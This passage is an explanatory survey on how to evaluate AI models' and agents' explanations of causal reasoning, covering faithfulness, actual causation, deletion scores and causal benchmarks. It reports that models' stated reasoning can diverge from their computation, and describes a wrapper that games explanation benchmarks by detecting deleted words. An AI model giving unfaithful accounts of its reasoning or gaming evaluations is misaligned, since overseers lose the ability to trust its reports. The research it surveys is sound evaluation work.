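# How to evaluate explanations of causal reasoning in AI agents and large models

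## What is being explained and what makes an explanation good

AI models and agents often give reasons for what they do. An agent is a model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling tools such as a search engine or a payment system. A chatbot might justify its answer to a medical question, and an agent might explain why it canceled an order. Engineers also build separate tools to explain what a model does. Researchers call work on these explanations explainable AI. Part of that work is evaluating whether an explanation is right, whether it leaves out something that mattered, and whether it helps the reader. The explained system is the model or agent whose answer or action needs explaining.

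A good deal of current work depends on such explanations. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 papers from 2024 and 2025 on chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, and used GPT-4o to classify them by what they claimed about that text. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or safety argument would fail if the text did not match the model's computation. The same was true of 14 of the 35 medical papers.

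### Two meanings of "explaining causal reasoning"

An "explanation of causal reasoning" can mean an account of why one thing causes another in the world, such as why smoking leads to lung cancer. It can also mean an account of what caused the model or agent to answer or act as it did.

Suppose a model forecasts drownings in a seaside town using only ice cream sales, and it predicts an unusually high number for Saturday. "Hot weather draws more people into the water" is a good explanation of the drownings but a false explanation of the forecast, since the model has no temperature data. The model predicted more drownings because ice cream sales went up, but those sales don't cause drownings, so banning ice cream wouldn't prevent any.

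When asked for 36 + 59, Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 95, and when asked how it got there, it describes the school method of carrying the 1. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced the model's internal computation in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). According to Anthropic's summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), one path estimates the rough size of the sum while another works out the last digit, and the two then combine. Carrying the 1 therefore correctly explains why the sum is 95, but not how the model computed it. Arithmetic is not causal, but the same distinction applies to explanations of causal reasoning.

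The two meanings call for different tests. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) tests the first by giving a model an assertion and a reason, then asking it to answer yes or no to whether the reason explains the assertion rather than merely sounding related. Grading these answers requires only the facts. The second meaning concerns what caused an answer, and testing that requires experiments on the system that gave it.

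People easily confuse the two meanings. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) attributes this partly to vocabulary, since words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" lead readers to infer causes in the world. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) treats loan decisions as a subtle case. "With a higher income you would have got the loan" may be true of the bank's model, and if the model decides who gets a loan, it is also true of the world. But that doesn't mean a higher income would have made the applicant more likely to repay.

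In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Oh and Jin (2026) argue that better models and better explanations do not close this gap. A reliability check compares the predictions of a model h with the outcomes of f, the phenomenon it was trained to predict. A faithfulness check compares an explanation g with h, the model it explains. Neither check examines the causal structure of f, so both can come out perfect even if h reaches the right outcomes through a different process. Oh and Jin accept some philosophers' view that a good enough track record justifies belief on its own, but only for predictions, not for claims about mechanism. In their view, a faithful explanation of a reliable model can supply a hypothesis about the world, provided that theory or experiment from outside the model backs it up. The argument seems right. As long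 as heat drives both sales and swimming, the drowning forecast could be flawless even though sales do not cause drownings.

### Causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

Either meaning needs some account of what a cause is. The usual starting point is the philosopher David Lewis's remark, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001), that "We think of a cause as something that makes a difference". The difference is between what happened and what would have happened without the cause.

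A structural causal model makes this idea exact. It is a set of variables with equations that give the value of each one from the values of others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as its example:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob, flame and meat variables each range from 0 to 3, and the other inputs are 0 or 1. If the gas is connected, the knob is at 3, the igniter is pressed and the meat is on, the equations give a flame of 3 and well-done meat.

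An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside. In the equations, this replaces the line for that variable with a constant and leaves every other line unchanged. Setting the flame to low is written do(Flame = 1). The meat now comes out at 1, which is rare, but the gas level is still 3, because a change travels only from causes to effects. Someone who sees a low flame has reason to think that the knob is low, but someone who has set the flame by hand learns nothing about the knob.

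A counterfactual concerns what would have happened in this same case had something been different. For example, this steak would have been rare this evening had the flame been low. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) presents the three levels as a ladder, which it takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the writer Dana Mackenzie. The first level, seeing, covers how often I take an aspirin when I have a headache, P(Y = y | X = x). The second, doing, covers whether the headache will go if I take one now, P(Y = y | do(X = x)). The third, imagining, covers whether it would have gone had I taken one, and only this level requires the full equations. In AI research, "counterfactual" also refers to the altered input itself, such as the same loan application with a different age.

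AI systems are unusually good subjects for this kind of experiment. As Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction*, researchers can measure and set a neural network's internal variables exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or an economy.

### The refund agent

Consider an agent that handles refund requests for an online shop. Three facts matter, each either true (1) or false (0): the item is damaged (D), the delivery was late (L), and the customer is a member (M). The agent approves the refund (A = 1) by this rule:

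A = D or (L and M)

Five of the eight possible combinations qualify for approval under the rule: the four with damage, and a late delivery of an undamaged item to a member. In this case, all three facts hold. The agent approves and writes, "I approved because the item was damaged."

Under do(D = 0), the agent still approves, since the delivery was late and the customer is a member. It also approves under do(L = 0) or do(M = 0), since the damage is enough. Only an intervention that removes both grounds for approval, such as do(D = 0, L = 0), leads to a refusal. A test that removes one fact at a time would therefore give the wrong result that nothing caused the approval. Philosophers call this overdetermination, and it means an evaluator has to choose whether "because" requires a cause to be necessary, sufficient or something in between.

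The rule also doesn't determine how the agent reached its decision. Lewis distinguished overdetermination from pre-emption, in which one process cuts another off. In his example, one assassin fires and a second, seeing this, does not. Similarly, one refund agent might read the damage report and approve at once, without opening the delivery record. Another might look up all three facts and find two grounds for approval. The two agents would decide all eight cases alike, but "because the item was damaged" would fully explain the first agent's decision and give only one of the second agent's two grounds.

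### The kinds of explanation

The agent's sentence is a post-hoc explanation, which means it comes after the answer or action, while a chain of thought comes before. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, expresses the difference as probabilities. With chain of thought, a model generates a reasoning text r from the input x, and then an answer y from x and r. When the model predicts first and explains afterwards, y comes from x alone, and the explanation z comes from x and y. So a chain of thought can shape the answer, although it need not, while a post-hoc explanation comes too late to do so. Some systems produce post-hoc explanations with a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people.

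Other tools give importance scores, which attach a number to each feature or word of the input. The refund case would yield three scores, for D, L and M. LIME and SHAP are especially common methods. LIME fits a simple model to the system's behaviour near one input and reads the scores off that model. SHAP uses Shapley values from game theory, averaging what each feature adds across all combinations of the others. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, list the known weaknesses of both. LIME's scores need not add up to the system's output, and an absent feature can receive a score above zero. The computation needed for exact SHAP values grows exponentially with the number of features, and the user has to decide what "removing" a feature means.

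In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) compare an interventional way of filling in missing features with an observational way, which uses correlations in the data. If the drowning model is given a temperature reading that it ignores, the interventional score for temperature is zero, because changing the reading doesn't change the model's output. The observational score can be well above zero, because temperature is correlated with ice cream sales, which the model does use. Chen and colleagues argue that neither method is better in general, and that the choice depends on whether the user wants to learn about the model or about the data.

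Some explanations describe the internal computation instead. Geiger and colleagues observe that the weights and activation values are, in one sense, already a complete explanation, because they account for every output. People cannot understand an explanation in that form, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies the inner workings of neural networks, look for an algorithm that faithfully simplifies the network. The two-path account of 36 + 59 is an example.

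Agents need explanations on a larger scale, covering a run, which Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) define in *From Features to Actions* as a sequence of states, actions and observations. Runs raise different questions, such as why the agent chose a particular tool or why it never recovered from an early mistake. Logs often contain the agent's written reasoning, but Chaduvula and colleagues class this as self-reported and recommend comparing each stated intention with the action and tool output that followed.

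*Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues, 2026) builds such an account from the log alone. The method splits the user's goal into separate requirements. At each step, it records whether the agent's next action treats a requirement as settled and whether the log contains evidence for it, either in the agent's own text or in what the tools returned. If the refund agent approved on grounds of damage but its log contained no damage report, the method would label that requirement "ungrounded". If the log did contain the report but the agent acted as if it didn't, the label would be "missed external evidence". A language model then writes a short narrative from these records. The narrative can match the log perfectly without explaining what inside the model selected each action.

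### Five qualities of an explanation

Accuracy is the degree to which an explanation's statements are true of its target, the thing being explained. Evaluators have to name the target first, because the same statement can be true of the world and false of the system. Faithfulness is accuracy about what actually produced the system's output. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguished faithfulness from plausibility in terms that most later work has kept.

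Completeness is the degree to which an explanation names all the causes that mattered. The refund agent's sentence leaves out the late delivery and the membership, so it is incomplete if the agent used them. An explanation need not list everything, however. *ExSum* (2022) observes that the most correct explanation of an output would be the literal record of the computation, which would also be close to the least understandable.

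Researchers disagree about where completeness belongs. Barez and colleagues make it one of four conditions on a faithful chain of thought. The steps must be causally relevant, so that changing one can change the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning and not on some unstated motive. The text must be complete, disclosing all the critical causes. The reasoning must also be sound, meaning correct by the standards of logic or of the relevant field. They call all four necessary, yet they also grant that soundness is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly. The latter position is better. Soundness is a virtue in explanations of the world, but if a model reached its answer through a mistake, a faithful explanation of that answer has to include the mistake.

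Usefulness is how much an explanation helps its reader predict, decide or repair. Someone who takes the refund agent's sentence as the full rule will correctly expect approval for every damaged item, but will wrongly expect a refusal when a member's undamaged item arrives late.

An explanation can be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would trust the sensible-looking highlights, distrust the others and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. A faithful explanation can also leave readers worse off if they misunderstand it.

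### Why a plausible explanation need not be faithful

Readers judge an explanation by what they know about the subject, but the model may have reached the same answer another way. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) therefore concludes that even a plausible and correct explanation can be unfaithful, as when a model says it carried the 1 but added the numbers by a different method. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human ratings of explanations measure plausibility and should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who could see whether an explanation matched the model would not need the explanation. They apply the same reasoning to reference explanations written by people, which reflect how a person would solve the task.

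Training probably widens the gap. Anthropic suggests that Claude learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had no such guide when learning to do it. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that training on human feedback, which rewards answers people like, may work against faithful self-explanation. Both suggestions are conjectures. Barez and colleagues suggest that the gap is also structural, because a network runs many computations in parallel but text can present only one step at a time, so an explanation tends to follow one path and omit the rest. They acknowledge that most of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

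A false explanation is most dangerous when someone acts on it. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation of how the model reached it. If the explanation is false, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that strict faithfulness is unattainable because an explanation is by definition an approximation that loses information. They ask instead how faithful an explanation is, for which model and on which inputs. Even this is hard to measure because, as Sun stresses, nobody can directly observe a model's reasoning and compare it with the explanation. Researchers have to test for something that faithfulness should imply, and each test relies on an assumption. One common assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg list is that two models make the same predictions if and only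 if they reason in the same way. The two refund agents violate this assumption because they make the same decisions, but one never opens the delivery record.

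## When a cited cause is correct and a set of causes is complete

To judge the sentence "I approved because the item was damaged", an evaluator has to decide when a cited cause is correct and when a list of causes is complete. Philosophers and computer scientists have written exact definitions, but these disagree about cases like the refund, where the item was damaged, the delivery was late and the customer is a member, so there are two grounds for approval.

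### Necessary and sufficient causes

The but-for test, which courts use, counts X as a cause of Y if Y would not have happened without X. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume. In a structural causal model, the test is applied with a single intervention, changing X to see whether Y changes. In the refund case, none of the three facts passes the test, because removing any one of them still leaves a ground for approval.

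A cause that passes the test is necessary. A sufficient cause guarantees the outcome. Damage is sufficient, since the agent approves every damaged item whatever the values of L and M. Lateness isn't sufficient alone, but lateness and membership together are.

Pearl turned both ideas into probabilities, which Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, define for a cause X and an outcome Y that are each either 0 or 1:

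- Probability of necessity: PN = P(Y would be 0 under do(X = 0) | X = 1, Y = 1)
- Probability of sufficiency: PS = P(Y would be 1 under do(X = 1) | X = 0, Y = 0)

Suppose the eight combinations of D, L and M are equally common. The agent would have refused three quarters of the approved requests with a damaged item had the item been intact, so PN for damage is 3/4. It would have approved every refused request had the item been damaged, so PS is 1. For lateness, PN is 1/3 and PS is 1/2. These figures are for refunds in general. PN for damage drops to 0 once we know that this delivery was late and this customer is a member.

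In medicine or law, nobody can observe the same person both with and without the cause, so data usually give only a range for PN. Tian and Pearl show that PN has an exact value if nothing else influences both cause and outcome and the cause never prevents the outcome. Then PN = 1 − 1/RR, where RR, the relative risk, is how many times more common the outcome is when the cause is present. Damage raises the approval rate from 1/4 to 1, so RR is 4 and PN is again 3/4. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) keeps Pearl's definitions and uses partial knowledge of the causal structure to narrow the range. PN is easier to find for an AI system, at least when its output doesn't vary at random, because evaluators can run the system on both inputs.

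### Actual causes

Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern made the best-known attempt to handle cases where the but-for test fails. They published a definition of causality in 2001 and updated it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares both with a third version. All three require that the cause and the outcome actually happened, and that the cause has no superfluous parts. They also require that changing the cause would change the outcome, possibly while the evaluator holds other variables at chosen values. The versions differ in which values the evaluator may choose.

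The two earlier versions let the test give other variables values they did not actually have, as long as the cited cause would still bring about the outcome. If the delivery had been on time, approval would have depended on damage, so damage is a cause. Lateness and membership are also causes, because approval would have depended on each of them if the item had been intact.

The 2005 update fixed a problem that Halpern illustrates with a rule of the same form as the refund rule. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads and shoots. A loads, B doesn't shoot, and C does. Under the 2001 version, A's loading is a cause of the death. Likewise, if a non-member receives a damaged item late, lateness is a cause of the approval under that version, since it would have mattered for a member with an intact item. The update requires the cause to keep producing the outcome even if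 the evaluator makes only some of the supposed changes. Lateness fails this requirement, because if the evaluator changes only the item's condition, the customer is a non-member with a late but intact item and gets no refund.

Halpern's 2015 version lets an evaluator hold other variables only at their actual values. In the original refund case, L and M are both 1, so the agent approves with or without damage. Changing damage and lateness together produces a refusal, as does changing damage and membership together. "Damaged and late" and "damaged and a member" are therefore joint causes, and damage alone is only part of a cause. Halpern likewise treats lightning and a dropped match as each only part of a cause when either would have started a forest fire.

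The disagreement matters less than it seems. Halpern notes that what people ordinarily call a cause often corresponds to part of a cause in the 2015 version, and he proves that any such part is a cause in both earlier versions. A reasonable rule for grading explanations is therefore to accept a cited fact if it is part of a cause. By that rule, the refund agent's sentence is correct.

The verdict also depends on which variables the evaluator includes. For the refund agent that approves on reading the damage report and never opens the delivery record, the evaluator can add a variable for whether the agent finds a valid late-delivery claim. Its value is 0. If the evaluator holds it at 0 and removes the damage, the agent refuses. Damage alone is then a cause even in the 2015 version, and lateness is not part of any cause. For the agent that looks up all three facts, the new variable is 1 and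 the joint causes remain. The definition can therefore separate pre-emption from overdetermination, but only if the evaluator knows what the agent looked up.

Halpern shows that adding other variables, such as one recording that both grounds applied, can turn parts of causes into causes. He considers this a strength, because including a mechanism in the model suggests that we care about it. But two teams that choose different variables could grade the same sentence differently. Halpern concedes that no one can convincingly show that a definition of causation is right, only that it is useful.

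### What the listener already knows

A correct cause may explain nothing to someone who already knew it. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl, 2008) defines an explanation relative to the situations the listener considers possible. The outcome must hold in all of these situations. The explanation must be enough to count as a cause in every situation where it is true, and it must contain nothing superfluous. The listener must also be unsure whether the explanation is true.

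For a supervisor who knows the refund rule and that the agent approved the refund, but none of the facts of the case, five situations are possible. "The item was damaged" is an explanation, and so is "the delivery was late and the customer is a member". If the supervisor already knows about the damage, only the second is an explanation. A supervisor who knows that the item was intact needs no explanation, because only one situation is possible.

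"The delivery was late" is a partial explanation. Halpern and Pearl define its goodness as the probability that it is a cause, given that it is true. Explanatory power uses the probabilities the listener had before learning the outcome. It is the probability, given the stated fact, that the outcome would occur with that fact as a cause. If all eight combinations are equally likely at the start, the supervisor's explanations score as follows.

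| Explanation | Probability after approval | Goodness | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 4/5 | 1 | 1 |
| Late | 3/5 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Late and a member | 2/5 | 1 | 1 |

Adding membership to an explanation that cites lateness doubles its explanatory power but makes it less likely to be true. Halpern and Pearl find this tension typical and see no obvious way to resolve it. Their measure avoids confusing correlation with causation. Rain is more likely when the barometer falls, but the falling barometer has no explanatory power because it never causes rain.

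### Explanations that guide action

Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, requires a sufficient explanation to give the values that guarantee the outcome and to list any variables that nobody may interfere with, so that people can act on it. In one example, a bank grants a loan if income plus five times savings exceeds 225,000, and savings equal three tenths of income plus an initial deposit. An applicant with an income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 has savings of 40,000 and qualifies. If the bank says only that this income and deposit are enough, the applicant might spend 20,000 of the savings and lose the loan. But savings of 45,001 are enough whatever happens to the other variables.

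Counterfactual explanations, which give a change that would have led to a different outcome, need the same care. Suppose an applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 doesn't qualify. The applicant would need an income just over 100,000 if savings stayed fixed, but just over 85,000 would be enough if savings rose with income as usual.

Beckers places actual causes between sufficient and counterfactual explanations. An actual cause must be part of a concise sufficient explanation, and the alternative to that cause must not explain the outcome better. For example, suppose a fire sets off sprinklers, which save the building. With the fire, the building is guaranteed to survive as long as the sprinklers work, but without a fire, it would survive whether or not they worked. The fire is therefore not a cause of the building's survival.

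In the refund case, damage is one concise sufficient explanation, and lateness together with membership is another, so all three facts are causes. This suggests a workable standard: an explanation is complete if it gives every minimal set of facts that the system used and that was sufficient for the outcome. If the agent looked up all three facts, its sentence is incomplete because it gives only one of the two sets.

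Beckers also proves that the different notions of sufficiency are equivalent if no input influences another. An evaluator who edits the fields of a form directly can rely on this equivalence. Many agents don't meet the condition, because one input can affect which others the agent receives. For example, removing a damage report may lead the agent to open the delivery record.

### Deletion scores

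Researchers who study text classifiers needed something they could compute without a causal model. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two scores for a rationale, meaning the part of the input that supposedly produced the output. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class on input x, and let r be the rationale:

- Comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
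- Sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because deleting it should make the model less confident, and low sufficiency, because the rationale alone should keep the model confident. For methods that give every word an importance score, DeYoung and colleagues average the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words.

LIME scored 0.187 for comprehensiveness and 0.093 for sufficiency on movie reviews, compared with 0.058 and 0.330 for random importance scores. The model's attention weights, which show how strongly it draws on each word, matched human-marked passages better than LIME did but scored only 0.129 for comprehensiveness.

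To illustrate what the scores measure with the refund rule, we treat approval as a probability of 1, refusal as a probability of 0, and deleting a fact as setting its value to 0.

| Cited facts | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|
| Damaged | 0 | 0 |
| Late | 0 | 1 |
| Late and a member | 0 | 0 |
| Damaged and late | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

Comprehensiveness is a but-for test on the whole rationale, so damage alone gets the worst score even though it is a real ground for approval. "Damaged and late" gets perfect scores on both measures but leaves out membership. A high comprehensiveness score therefore doesn't show that a rationale is complete.

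Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that the two scores can also rank explanations in opposite orders. Suppose the shop accepts a damage claim only with a photo, and this customer sent one. Comprehensiveness then favours "damaged and late", because deleting both facts removes both grounds for approval. Sufficiency favours "damaged, with a photo", because those facts are enough for approval on their own. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the word "faithful" doesn't settle which score to use, so evaluators must justify their choice by what the explanation claims and what it is for.

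Developers can also inflate both scores. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a wrapper that detects whether words have been deleted from an input and changes the model's confidence to raise the scores. On a dataset of clinical trial reports, the wrapper raised the comprehensiveness of random importance scores from 0.05 to 0.65, the same as LIME's with the wrapper. The model's accuracy on normal inputs did not change.

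Even without gaming, deletion produces text unlike anything the model saw in training. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, object that the model has learned nothing about such inputs, so its response depends on accidents such as its random starting weights, while readers expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned. The more common objection is that nobody can tell whether confidence fell because information was missing or because the text looked strange. They find that objection too weak, since for a given trained model the deletion did cause the fall.

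As a remedy, Hase and colleagues add copies of the training texts with most words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets. It also requires retraining, so the scores describe the retrained model, not one already in use. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes a variant that needs no retraining and masks only a fraction of each word's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model.

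Neither score suits free text, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) points out. The agent's sentence isn't a piece of its input, so someone has to decide which input facts it refers to. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) adapts sufficiency, completeness and necessity to chains of thought, partly by blocking the model's attention to parts of the text. In a validation test on two models, every measure distinguished between them, but the attention-blocking measure of necessity ranked them in the wrong order.

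### Completeness against brevity

The easiest way to score well on both deletion tests is to cite the entire input, but such a rationale is complete without being informative. Comparing only rationales of equal length removes this advantage. Halpern, Pearl and Beckers all exclude superfluous parts in their definitions.

Removing unnecessary parts can make an explanation much shorter. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, replaced each step of a correct chain of thought, let a model continue from there, and dropped the step if the new chains still reached the correct answer. On grade-school math problems, one version of the method cut chains from 8.1 steps to 2.0, and accuracy rose from 90% to 97%. Because the procedure checks against the correct answer, it finds the steps that a good solution needs, but the model may have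 used others when it first answered.

Once an explanation contains only necessary material, shortening it further means leaving some of that material out. The complete account of the refund gives two grounds, and a system with hundreds of inputs may have far more. Chou and colleagues cite the computer scientist Tim Miller's point that explanations can select a few causes instead of giving them all. Which causes to keep depends on the reader. A customer who wants to know why the refund arrived may need only the damage, but an engineer about to change the membership rule needs the other ground too.

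## Scoring explanations of causal claims about the world

When a model explains why one thing causes another in the world, only the facts matter for grading, so researchers can write an answer key in advance or compute one.

### e-CARE and its quality score

*e-CARE* (Du, Ding and colleagues, 2022) is an early large collection of such questions. Each of its 21,324 questions has a premise, two possible causes or effects, and a written explanation of the right choice. In one, Tom holds a copper block and heats it on a fire, and the model has to choose whether his fingers feel burnt or the block stays the same. The reference explanation is that copper is a good thermal conductor. People answered 92% of a sample correctly. BERT, the best language model in the study, answered 75% of the test set correctly.

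A correct explanation may share few words with the reference, so Du and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no reference. Their Causal Explanation Quality (CEQ) score measures how much an explanation X strengthens the estimated link between a cause C and an effect E:

- CEQ = cs(C, E | X) − cs(C, E)
- cs(C, E | X) = the larger of cs(C + X, E) and cs(C, E + X)

Here cs is causal strength, and C + X means the cause with the explanation added to the end. To find the causal strength of two texts, the method pairs every word of one with every word of the other, adds up the strengths of the pairs, and divides by the total number of words. The strength of a pair depends on how often the two words occur together in a large body of text:

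cs(w₁, w₂) = Count(w₁, w₂) / (Count(w₁) × Count(w₂)^0.66)

This version of the copper example uses invented strengths and only the words "copper", "heats" and "fire" from the cause and "fingers" and "burnt" from the effect. If the six pairs add up to 1.0, the causal strength is 1.0/5 = 0.20. The explanation contributes "copper", "thermal" and "conductor". Adding these to the cause creates six new pairs, and if those add up to 0.8, the strength becomes 1.8/8 = 0.225. Adding them to the effect instead creates nine new pairs, and if those add up to 1.4, the strength becomes 2.4/8 = 0.30. CEQ is the larger of these two strengths minus the original, or 0.30 - 0.20 = 0.10.

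This calculation doesn't depend on whether the explanation is true, so "Copper is a poor thermal conductor" would score about the same. Even repeating the cause as its own explanation would earn a positive score, since doubling the cause gives 2.0/8 = 0.25, a CEQ of at least 0.05.

The experiments show the same weakness. GPT-2, an early language model, described lysozyme as a chemical produced by a bacterium, but it is an antibacterial enzyme that the human body makes. That explanation scored 0.193 on CEQ, above the 0.144 average for explanations written by people. Human raters accepted only 20% of GPT-2's explanations but 89.5% of those by people. CEQ correlated weakly with the human ratings, at 0.247, though the correlations for two standard measures of word overlap were far lower, at 0.032 and 0.021. CEQ doesn't measure completeness either, and Du and colleagues say they did not intend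 even the reference explanations to be exhaustive.

Haghighat and Janzing (2026), in *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, develop a sounder relative of this idea that uses probabilities of events instead of word counts. Their pathway explanation score is:

1 − log P(all events in the account, if we bring about the root causes) / log P(the event to explain)

Suppose a storm hits a data center on one day in 1,000 and always cuts the power. The backup generator then fails one time in 1,000, and a failure destroys data one time in 100. (The probabilities are from their paper, but the story is only an illustration.) If data loss can happen in no other way, its probability is 1 in 100 million. An account with the storm as its only root cause scores 3/8, because the generator is still very unlikely to fail in a storm. Adding the generator's failure as a second root cause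 raises the score to 3/4. The score can reveal a gap in an account, but only if someone already knows the probabilities and the causal structure.

### Checking each step against a causal graph

Researchers can know both if they invent the problem. CLadder, a 2023 benchmark, generates questions from causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effects. According to *RE-IMAGINE* (2025), each item combines a graph, a query, a program that computes the answer, and a template that turns everything into ordinary language. The questions cover all three of Pearl's levels, and every answer is yes or no.

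A question in this style might say that half of all days are hot, and that someone drowns on 4% of hot days and 1% of cool days, whatever the ice cream sales. Sales are high on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool days. Would forcing sales down make a drowning less likely? A full solution has four steps, and an evaluator can check each one:

1. Graph: heat affects both sales and drownings, and neither of those affects the other.
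2. Type of query: the question is about an intervention, so it asks for P(drowning | do(low sales)).
3. Formula: P(drowning | hot) × P(hot) + P(drowning | cool) × P(cool).
4. Arithmetic: 0.04 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.025. The result for high sales is the same, so the answer is no.

A model that mistook this for a question about observation would compare a drowning rate of 3.7% on high-sales days with 1.3% on low-sales days and answer yes. The evaluator could trace the error to step 2. A model could also guess "no" and get full marks for the answer. This matters because evaluations often rely on final-answer accuracy alone, as *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) notes.

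Formulas are hard to grade because the same quantity can be written in many ways. In the drowning example, P(drowning | do(low sales)) equals P(drowning), but a program that compares strings would treat them as different answers. *Uncovering Hidden Correctness in LLM Causal Reasoning via Symbolic Verification* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DoVerifier, a checker that searches for a way to turn one expression into the other using the rules of probability and Pearl's do-calculus. Do-calculus has three rules for when a graph allows someone to drop an observation, drop an intervention, or swap one for the other. On CLadder, DoVerifier raised the share of Mistral-7B's formulas marked correct from 58% to 94%. The share for instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B rose only from 88% to 90%, since most of its formulas already matched the reference. A formula that passes is valid only for the graph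 the checker used, and in these tests the model could supply that graph, so an evaluator has to check the graph separately.

### Recent results on CLadder

*Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 9,866 newly generated CLadder questions. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly with reasoning and 81.4% without it. With reasoning, GPT-5.2 scored 91.7% and Sol, the larger GPT-5.6 model, scored 93.5%. GPT-4.1, from 2025, scored 75.6%.

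These scores are less impressive given how well a much simpler method does. Clarke and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on surface features such as the length of the question and whether the first probability is larger than the second. It scored 86.8%. In one type of question, the answer depends only on the wording and is always no if the question asks whether X affects Y, and always yes if it asks whether X does not affect Y.

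Clarke and colleagues then removed the causal graph, the background conditions, or both. Five frontier models lost only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy. Removing some or all of the probabilities made the answers impossible to calculate, yet accuracy stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 always answered one question correctly, but was almost always wrong when "hard-working" was changed to "working". Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned CLadder's patterns from copies of the data on the internet.

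That is plausible, but common sense could account for part of the result. Many of the questions are about familiar subjects, so a model might guess a missing graph, or the direction of an effect, from the variable names. Clarke and colleagues also tried CounterBench, a similar benchmark with abstract names. The GPT models scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, where chance is 50%, and turning on reasoning made little difference. This fits the team's account, although the prompt asked for a one-word answer and the test covers only counterfactuals. The experiments show that a high CLadder score is weak evidence that a model can reason about causes, but they don't show that these models cannot. Grading the written steps would at least make the test harder to pass, since a random forest produces no graph or formula.

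### Explaining a research design

CLadder also doesn't test whether a model can judge if the evidence supports a causal claim at all, which matters in practice. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that each question supplies the graph and the numbers, so the model never has to make that judgment.

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) gets closer to that judgment with 174 questions about real datasets from political science papers and textbooks. The model has to estimate an effect and specify the research design behind the estimate, including the treatment, outcome and control variables. A program checks the design field by field. The controls must include every variable needed to separate the effect from other influences and exclude any that would bias the estimate, such as variables that the treatment changes.

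GPT-5.3 chose the right general strategy in 81.0% of cases and included all the necessary controls in 75.9%, but only 37.9% of its designs passed every check. 83.3% of its estimates fell within the reference's 95% confidence interval, so in at least 45% of cases the model produced an estimate within the interval from a design that failed at least one check. In 24 cases, it treated an observational study as a randomized trial and used no controls, apparently because the question contained the word "assignment".

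The 37.9% figure is probably too harsh. The benchmark accepts only one design per question, although several may be defensible. In 28 of the 108 failures, the errors included calling an effect at a cutoff a "local" average effect instead of a "conditional" one, but researchers often say "local" too.

### Causal epistemic consistency

Some causal claims have no reference answer, because the strength of a cause depends on circumstances that nobody has measured. In *Nuance Matters*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) instead test whether a model's judgments are consistent with each other, which they call causal epistemic consistency.

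They start from 1,970 pairs of causes and effects, such as global economic integration and widening income gaps. Each pair comes with one supporter, a circumstance that makes the effect more likely to follow, and one defeater, which makes it less likely. For this pair, a supporter might be that the gains go mostly to skilled workers, and a defeater might be that governments redistribute them. The model writes two weaker and two stronger versions of each, making ten statements in all. The same model then ranks the ten from strongest defeater to strongest supporter, and three metrics compare this ranking with the order it intended when writing:

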